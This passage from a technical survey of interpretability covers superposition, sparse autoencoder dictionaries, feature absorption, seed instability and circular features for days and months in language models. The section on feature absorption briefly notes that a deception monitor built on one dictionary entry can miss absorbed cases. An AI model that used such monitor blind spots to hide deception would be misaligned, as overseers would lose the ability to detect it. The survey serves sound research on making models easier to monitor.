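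*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also proves that, for yes-or-no features, adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't remove the nearly quadratic dimension requirement. This is consistent with the toy model, where the ReLU let the network store more features than dimensions. The toy model's loss is an average, so it can be low even if the network makes errors on the rare inputs where both features are active. The capacity result doesn't allow errors on any permitted combination of features.

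Features can be written along directions that are nearly parallel to one another, but the probe for each feature must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. For example, every feature could add the same large vector plus a small one of its own, as long as the probes ignore the shared part. If the probes and feature vectors all have length close to 1, however, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular to one another.

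The number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions only if the number active at once stays fixed. In the toy model, each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so about pm of the m features are active at once, and this number grows as features are added. Elhage and colleagues therefore conclude from compressed sensing that the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension, which is about 22 when p is 1% and 145 when p is 0.1%.

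### Computing with shared neurons

Storing a feature only preserves a value that an earlier layer computed. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can also compute with shared neurons by training one with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs, which could now be negative. Without sharing, each absolute value needs two neurons. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons.

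One pattern in the weights shows how this can work. A neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and has output weights of ½ for the first answer and 2 for the second. If only x₂ is active and equals −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to the second answer and only ¼ to the first. If only x₁ is active and equals 1, the neuron adds the correct 1 to the first answer, but it also adds 4 to the second, which should be 0. Another neuron then strongly inhibits the second answer, and the output's ReLU turns the negative total into 0.

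Computing new features takes more neurons than storing the same number. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks whose weights can be set to produce any chosen ordering of N outputs, where each output indicates whether two particular input features are both active. There are N! possible orderings, so specifying one takes about N log N bits. A few layers of d neurons, with a few bits per weight, can hold on the order of d² bits, so N can be at most on the order of d²/log d. For 10,000 neurons this is about ten million, whereas the same layer could hold ten billion nearly perpendicular directions.

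A single fixed task may need fewer neurons, because the weights don't have to select it from many alternatives. Shi and colleagues describe a layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs at once. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it turns on when at least two of them are active. A later layer computes whether two particular inputs are both active by averaging the neurons connected to both. For a fixed number of active inputs, the width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. But for a million inputs, that power is 25 billion, so we can conclude little from the result about networks of realistic size.

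In a deep network, errors can also build up from layer to layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises two ways of controlling them. One alternates computation with approximate error correction, which lets a network of width d simulate sparse circuits of width about d^1.5. The other applies a threshold after each stage, which allows circuit widths close to d².

It is less clear when training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that computes the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, and the original researchers took this as evidence of shared computation. A later study traced the advantage to a flaw in the setup, which had mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared. A third study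 removed the mixing and used the fourth power of each error in the loss instead of its square, which penalises ignoring an input much more heavily. The network then did share computation, with 5 to 7 neurons for each input and 10 to 12 inputs for each neuron.

### Superposition and composition

Composition, like superposition, lets a network represent many things with few neurons. *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (Olah, 2023) contrasts the two using examples that Thorpe published in 1989. Suppose a network has to represent 16 objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. A local code has one neuron for each object. A compositional code has four neurons for colours and four for shapes, so a red square activates two of the eight. A dense code has four on-or-off neurons and gives each object an arbitrary pattern across them.

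In the compositional code, anything the next layer learns about red also applies to red shapes it has never encountered. Hinton and colleagues had this kind of generalisation in mind in their example of chimpanzees, gorillas and onions. The dense code doesn't allow it for most colours, because a weighted sum of its neurons can't pick them out, but the 16 objects it represents needn't have anything in common. Olah argues that these two benefits, which are often both credited to distributed representations, come from different strategies and compete with each other.

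A group of neurons has a limited number of states, which its features must share. Twenty yes-or-no neurons have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and 20 features that can occur in any combination use all of them. If exactly one feature is active at a time, the same neurons can represent 1,048,576 features. If exactly two are active, the neurons can represent 1,448 features, which form 1,047,628 pairs. These figures only count states, and a network that has to read the features easily would need more neurons.

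A network can mix the two strategies if few features are active at once. In another of Thorpe's codes, colours share one set of neurons and shapes share another. For example, green might activate neurons A and B, and square D and E. Individual neurons are then polysemantic, but the code still represents colour and shape separately.

### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

A neuron can respond to unrelated properties even when a layer has a dimension for every feature. In the imaginary fruit network, yellowness and roundness have perpendicular directions, so they don't interfere, but each coordinate depends on both properties. Rotating the layer would give each feature its own coordinate. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity mainly to this freedom to change coordinates. That explanation fits best for layers without a nonlinear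 function, because a ReLU tends to make features line up with neurons.

Bereska and Gavves mention noise during training as another possible cause. Dropout, which switches off random neurons, can lead a network to spread each feature over several neurons so that the feature survives when one is switched off. Those neurons may then carry other features too.

Random starting weights may also cause features to share a neuron. Shi and colleagues describe work on networks with at least as many neurons as features, in which two features sometimes start out strongest on the same neuron. Noise, or penalties that encourage sparse activity, can then keep them there. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused.

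Finally, a neuron may have a single meaning that the researcher doesn't recognise. Someone who had never heard of entropy might find a neuron that responds both to a gas being heated and to two gases mixing, and conclude that it had two meanings. A larger dictionary wouldn't correct this mistake, because the neuron represents only one feature.

### Finding superposition in a real network

Shi and colleagues adopt a definition in which features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single method of reading recovers each of them to a stated accuracy. The definition doesn't refer to neurons. To show that a layer with d dimensions stores more than d features, researchers would have to show that more than d features meet both conditions. In the toy model, they can check this by comparing the outputs with the inputs. A language model's features aren't known in advance, so researchers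 have to propose a list of them.

The result can depend on which features researchers list. For example, the two numbers that represented red and blue eggs and cubes can be described as colour and shape, or as four features, one for each type of object. A probe can recover each of the four features perfectly by taking the dot product with that type's direction, such as (1, 1) for red cubes, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. The layer therefore passes the test with four features in two dimensions, even though colour and shape explain the same vectors without superposition. To make a convincing case for superposition, researchers would also have to rule out shorter descriptions such as colour and shape.

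Some evidence from language models points towards superposition. Shi and colleagues discuss a study of the Pythia models in which individual neurons in early layers responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from other combinations of its tokens. We would expect these results if features overlapped, but the researchers didn't try to show that there were more features than neurons.

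If each token in the vocabulary counts as a feature, the output layer provides a more complete list of features. Random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so doubling a model's width should roughly halve any loss caused by interference. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the loss of several language models fell approximately as 1/d^0.91. Shi and colleagues consider this compatible with superposition in the output layer, but say that the mechanism hasn't been established and that the analysis didn't measure the intermediate layers.

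Superposition could also help explain adversarial examples. An attacker can make small changes to many features that interfere with the same target, so that their effects add up. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a later experiment on a small classifier with as many dimensions as classes, in which none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In larger networks, researchers have had to estimate the number of features indirectly, and they have reached conflicting results on whether training against attacks reduces that number.

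A better test would fit probes for more than d independently varying properties, check them on new inputs and compare the results with those from an untrained network. The comparison matters because, as Shi and colleagues note, even suitable random layers can make the AND of every pair of inputs readable. Counting the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can't replace this test, because researchers choose the dictionary's size. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has 34 million directions, of which about 12 million are ever active. Gemma Scope is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers warn that many of the directions probably overlap, and that having 30 million of them wouldn't show that there are 30 million features.

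## Whether a representation has one correct set of features

A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose its dictionary size, sparsity and initial random weights. In practice, these choices greatly affect which directions the dictionary contains. If a representation has one correct set of features, every good dictionary should contain roughly the same directions. Researchers disagree about whether this variation is a fault of the method or a sign that several sets of features fit the activations equally well.

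### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector a into a long list f, with one number for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions in those amounts to give a reconstruction â:

f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)
â = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the average of

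‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activation of the entries and so pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If the directions could have any length, the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling every direction and halving every activation.

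The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate activations. If a single entry should have the value t, the loss is (t − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = t − λ/2. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations for each input. Neither version uses information about what the entries mean or what later layers do with them.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to Korean text, academic citations, web requests and English dialogue. A dictionary with 4,096 entries included some that responded to much more specific inputs, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. When the researchers held an entry at a high value, the model wrote the matching kind of text. They chose a simple encoder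 partly because a more powerful method might find features that the network itself can't access.

Researchers later trained larger dictionaries for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In Anthropic's notes of July 2024, Olah estimated how much a dictionary of 13 million features had missed. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or over a billion. The estimate assumes that each thing a model has information about has its own direction. A model might instead represent an intersection by combining the features of its two streets, so features for a hundred streets could cover all 4,950 possible pairs.

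### A red egg in two dictionaries

Suppose a layer has four numbers, and red, blue, egg and cube are represented by perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation vector of a red egg is red + egg. One dictionary has an entry for each attribute, and another has an entry for each of the four types of object. Since red + egg has length √2, the "red egg" entry, scaled to length 1, is (red + egg)/√2.

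| Dictionary | Entries | Active for a red egg | Total activation | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes | 4 | red, egg | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Objects | 4 | red egg | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

The two dictionaries are the same size and both reconstruct every picture exactly, but the penalty is 2λ for the attributes and √2λ for the objects, so training favors the objects. The encoder can also detect the objects. With weights √2(red + egg) and a bias of −√2, the "red egg" entry is √2 for a red egg and 0 for the other three types.

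We built this layer from attributes, so the dictionary with the lower loss doesn't match how we made the data. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 would have the same loss with either dictionary, because both have zero error and neither needs more than two active entries. Which one it learns could then depend on its random starting weights.

The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can hold all the attributes but not all nine objects, while one with nine entries can hold every object. The result depends on the pictures too, because a dictionary of objects couldn't rebuild a picture of a plain patch of red.

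### What larger dictionaries add

Bricken and colleagues found that features split as dictionaries grow. With 512 entries, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. They hadn't been looking for that distinction, which is some evidence that splitting can reveal real structure.

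Entries can also merge as a dictionary grows, so the splits don't form a neat tree. Leask and colleagues moved entries between eight GPT-2 dictionaries, which had from 768 to 98,304 entries, to see what the larger ones add. They wanted to know whether any of the dictionaries was canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of features that don't divide further.

Of the entries in the 1,536-entry dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, meaning no entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Adding such entries to the smallest dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. For example, the larger dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure", and the closest entries in the smallest one had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding entries that did have close counterparts usually made the reconstructions worse, because they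 then included the same information twice.

Leask and colleagues tested whether entries divide further by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. This autoencoder had 2,304 entries and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein combined entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

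This resembles the dictionary of objects, whose entries are sums of attributes. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A network might have a separate Einstein feature and place it near its features for scientists and Germany because all three have similar effects on the next word. The Einstein direction would then partly decompose into the other two even though it represented a single feature. The experiment with smaller dictionaries is stronger evidence, but only for the claim that those dictionaries are incomplete.

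### Features that absorb others

The saving that favours one entry for "red egg" over separate entries for "red" and "egg" also affects features that form a hierarchy. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. The word "short" has both features, so representing it with two separate entries takes a total activation of 2. If the entry for "short" instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can rebuild the vector by itself with an activation of √2, and the entry for "starts with S" stays off. The "starts with S" entry still turns on for "snake" and "sofa", so a researcher could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it detects every word that starts with S.

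In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption. They first produced it with four known features in 50 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, its entry absorbed the other's direction.

They then found the "short" case in a dictionary for Gemma 2. The main entry for words that start with S stayed off for "short", while the entry for "short" pointed slightly along the direction of a probe for that first letter. Its similarity to the probe was a fifth of the main entry's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the entry strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect once the researchers had taken the probe's direction out of the entry.

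Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested, and changing the size or sparsity didn't solve the problem. No dictionary identified first letters as well as a linear probe. Monitoring a model for deception with a single dictionary entry therefore risks missing cases that more specific entries have absorbed. Some newer designs change the structure of the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with groups of them.

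### Different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted two entries as shared if the encoder weights and the dictionary directions both gave that match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

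For a layer of Pythia 160M, the two runs shared 42% of the 32,768 entries in each dictionary. For Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of about 131,000. With nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses features that people would recognise.

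Earlier studies had reported much better agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, found that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose write that such studies used smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, and they found in their own tests that both differences increased the overlap.

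A larger replication suggests that the instability mainly affects less important features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 dictionary entries, on one layer of GPT-2. They called an entry stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also tried JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each entry, and hierarchical TopK ones, which train one dictionary to work with several values of k.

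| Type | Active entries per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

The ReLU version is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. Stability alone doesn't show that a dictionary is right, since a method could make the same mistake every time. In the red egg example, the penalty would lead every run to learn the objects as features.

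The unstable TopK entries were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and more of them responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable entries, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of the entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

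Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable entries are different ways of dividing up the same part of activation space. They tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to one plane. Different runs produced almost the same entries for the 80, but a typical entry for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. All the runs recovered the plane, but the directions within it differed. In GPT-2, the unstable entries from different runs also occupied similar subspaces. But the effective dimension of these subspaces was about 60% of the layer's, so many different sets of directions could fit within them.

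The features a dictionary learns also depend on how many activations it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off would therefore have a dictionary that reconstructs activations well but whose features mostly differ from the reference's.

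As a partial remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But the training made some entries less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

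### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders also find interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled entry based on texts that activated it. Each description was then scored by how well a language model could use it to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar.

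A random layer can preserve sparse structure that was already in its input. If the input is a sum of a few directions, such as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, a layer with weights W turns it into f₁Wd₁ + f₂Wd₂, which has just as many terms. Text has such structure from the start, because each token has its own embedding. The entries for random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that sparse autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones.

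Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control on their one-layer model. After they shuffled its weights, most of the dictionary entries they could interpret responded to single tokens. Entries are also less reproducible when a model's weights are random rather than trained. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few entries reappeared across seeds, although the automatic descriptions of entries could still score well.

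In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network but restricted what the dictionary could learn. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while ordinary dictionaries scored 0.90 and 0.72. This is somewhat weaker evidence against ordinary dictionaries than it seems, because a dictionary restricted to 0.8 can still learn a lot. Its directions can reach a similarity of 0.6 to features perpendicular to their starting points, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

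Shi and colleagues point out that dictionaries with completely fixed random directions do much worse than trained ones at controlling a known circuit in a language model. The gap between trained and untrained dictionaries also depends on the score used. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) finds that some scores for image features fall sharply when an untrained autoencoder replaces a trained one, while a measure of whether each entry has a single meaning hardly changes.

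### When the true directions are recoverable

Mathematicians have proved that sparse coding recovers the true directions under certain conditions. Finding which entries are active is easier when the dictionary is already known. In that case, if no two directions have a dot product larger than μ in absolute value, a vector can't be a sum of fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 entries in two different ways. In the dictionary of objects, a red egg and a red cube have a dot product of ½, so the limit is 1.5 and the guarantee covers only single objects. The binding problem occurs again with two objects, because a red egg plus a blue cube equals a blue egg plus a red cube.

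A sparse explanation with 100 active entries is guaranteed to be unique only if every overlap is below about 0.005, which is half the typical overlap between random directions in 10,000 dimensions. This guarantee covers the worst case, so most vectors may still have only one sparse explanation when overlaps are larger. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that researchers know little about whether the dictionaries sparse autoencoders learn meet such conditions, and that the usual encoder is probably too simple to find the solutions the theory covers.

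Learning the directions themselves requires further assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that two almost never occur together, provided that the dictionary is large enough and no two directions have a positive dot product. Our pictures violate the rarity assumption because each has both a colour and a shape. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows more features than dimensions and lets several be active at once, up to a fixed limit. Its theorem identifies the smallest set of features that explains the data, so six attributes would be a better answer than nine objects by that standard.

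Ghosh and colleagues prove that a training run on part of the data and a run on all of it will agree as the data grow. But they have to assume that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. When real runs disagree, either assumption could be false.

Korznikov and colleagues showed that a sparse autoencoder can miss the true features because of how it is trained. They generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a very similar method that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch instead of for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's result shows that the data were enough to determine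 the true directions.

In a more realistic version, the rarest features occurred about 20,000 times less often than the most common. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common. If language models have a billion rare features, dictionaries may reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of them.

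One remedy is to change the network so that the conditions hold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers fine-tuned a language model together with a sparse autoencoder and forced the dictionary's directions to be nearly perpendicular, so that each activation vector has a unique decomposition. This could produce models that are easier to monitor, but we still wouldn't know whether the original model had one correct set of features.

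### Do separate networks learn the same features?

Finding similar features in separately trained networks would be some evidence that features are not only products of the method. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different random weights, then trained a dictionary for each. They matched each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other whose activations on the same texts were most similar. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the networks' neurons. They take this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

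The features agreed less in their effects on output than in their activations. For the two Arabic script features, the correlation was 0.91 between activations but only 0.23 between effects, and such gaps were common. Both networks were also trained on the same kind of text. Since even random networks contain features for single tokens, some of the agreement may come from the text rather than from anything the networks learned. This concern applies less to the Othello network's features, because the board never appears in its input.

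Autoencoders can also learn similar features because they were trained in the same way. One study matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from researchers at DeepMind that all the autoencoders in that study had started from the same random seed, and think the study's positive results probably depended on this.

Other work compares whole sets of features. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding that the spaces spanned by features are similar across different language models. But two networks could have the same space and divide it into different features, as the runs with 20 features in a plane did. Lampinen and colleagues also showed that comparisons of whole representations tend to reflect the strongest features. Such comparisons could therefore miss differences in the weaker ones.

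### One set, several levels or a choice

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would find. They think many true features form tight clusters, and a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one entry. This conjecture explains feature splitting well, and would mean that a dictionary's exact size doesn't matter much.

But the conjecture can't be literally true for an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. If we ignore the decoder's bias, the total activation can never be less than the length of the activation vector, because a path made of several steps is at least as long as the straight line between its ends. A single entry that points exactly along the vector reaches this minimum. If size were unlimited, the dictionary with the lowest penalty would therefore have a separate entry for every input. Real dictionaries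 are much too small for that, but the same incentive favours one entry for red eggs over separate entries for red and egg. There could still be an ideal set, but finding it would require a different objective.

Paulo and Belrose think of features as useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can be divided further. On this view, "scientist" and "Einstein" are both correct, at different levels. Leask and colleagues aren't sure whether canonical features exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends describing a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition. These positions fit the results on size, but they don't explain why more than half of the TopK entries for GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run. That is easier to understand if some directions fit the activations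 much better than others.

The rest of the network could provide evidence missing from the activations, because the better description of the eggs and cubes depends on what the next layer uses. If a neuron there responds to anything red, a dictionary of objects describes it as having an equal weight for every red object, but doesn't explain why the weights are equal. This is one reason some researchers now decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. But neurons in the same layer may use different features, and then the best description would depend on which neuron we wanted to explain.

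## Features with more than one dimension

Most of the features so far have had a single number as their value. The month of the year doesn't fit this well because it runs in a cycle. On a line from 1 to 12, January and December are as far apart as possible, although they are neighbours. With two numbers, a network can instead put month k on a circle, at

(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12))

April (k = 4) is then at (−0.50, 0.87). Moving three months ahead is a quarter turn, which changes any point (x, y) to (−y, x). This takes April to July, at (−0.87, −0.50), and November, at (0.87, −0.50), to February, at (0.50, 0.87), so the same rule works across the end of the year. In general, adding n months turns the point by n twelfths of a full circle. For a fixed n, both new coordinates are weighted sums of the old ones, so one weight matrix can carry out the rotation. If n varies, the task is modular addition.

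The circle could count as one feature with two dimensions, as two features (the cosine and the sine), or as twelve features, one for each month.

### Splitting a feature into parts

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test. They define a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its values separates the coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

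- The groups are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The values are a mixture, in which some of the data vary only in a, with b fixed at zero, and the rest lie elsewhere. This happens if each breed of dog has its own direction, because a dog has only one breed.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. One example is a feature whose values are spread evenly around the unit circle. If x is 1, y has to be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no sizeable part of the data varies in only one dimension.

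Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close the data come. For independence, they calculate the least information that a gives about b under any rotation. For mixtures, they find the largest share of the data that fits in a narrow band around a straight line, extending to each side by a tenth of the data's typical distance from the line. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, the best band contains about 22% of them. If two features are each active half the time and never together, the points form a cross, and a band along one arm contains at least half of them.

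Taken literally, the definition makes a feature consisting of exactly seven points on a circle reducible, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Whether the days of the week form an irreducible feature therefore depends partly on whether any data lies between the seven points.

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in GPT-2 by sorting a sparse autoencoder's dictionary into 1,000 clusters of similar directions. They rebuilt activation vectors from one cluster at a time and scored the results for irreducibility. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each, the values lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and they don't know whether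 such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues then gave models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the 49 questions about days and 143 of the 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, even though it has the circles too.

To find out whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers fitted a probe that predicts a day's position on it from the activation vector at the day's name. They then moved the vector to another day's position and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions, so that the model couldn't get the original day from there. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. When they tried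 positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the position's angle.

These interventions show where the models get the starting day, but not that they find the answer by rotating it. Llama 3.1 8B apparently does something else. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it treats "six months after August" as 6 + 8, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. When they took the part of the activations that carries the sum in "6+8=" and copied it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from months into sums made it output the expected number, or that number plus 100, over 60% of the time, and never a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March, so the model hasn't yet subtracted 12 at this stage.

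The sum does lie on circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angle on the circle of period 10 represents 2, and the angle on the circle of period 2 represents an even number. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Unlike a ReLU, each of these neurons multiplies two quantities computed from the activation vector. In about 17 of the 28, one quantity depends on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the number to add.

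The addition happens at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This model uses a circle to represent the starting month and later the answer, but it uses other circles to do the addition, so anyone who saw only the month circle would probably have guessed the wrong algorithm.

### Rays, and what lies between them

In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah responded to Engels and colleagues by distinguishing between being one-dimensional and being able to add and scale. If a circular feature for days of the week scales, each point on the circle defines a ray from zero. Moving outwards along Tuesday's ray makes the feature more intense without changing the day, which depends only on the angle. A probe or steering vector for Tuesday uses one ray, so the many successful experiments with single directions aren't evidence against curved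 features.

Any curve can then be described as a collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray. Olah suggests that continuity could be used to decide whether this description or a single feature with several dimensions is more natural. For example, a network placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence for the single feature.

Engels and colleagues had tried something similar with Mistral 7B. "Very early on Monday" gave a vector shifted towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" gave one shifted towards Tuesday. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published further evidence for a continuous circle in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which compares two ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B from Monday to Friday. Moving the activation vector along a smooth curve through the days shifted probability from Monday to Tuesday,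 then Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Moving it in a straight line made the model predict words that aren't days. On an even circle of seven days, the midpoint of that line is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are, so it isn't close to any of them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) adds that distances along such curves correlate strongly with how much the model's output probabilities differ.

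In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute the continuous interpretation. In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a clock time moved a day's vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vector about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a separate direction for lateness changed the prediction by more than an hour.

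Goodfire's smooth changes came from steering at a layer close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They interpret this as a sign of seven separate states, though the pattern is partly due to each day having its own token.

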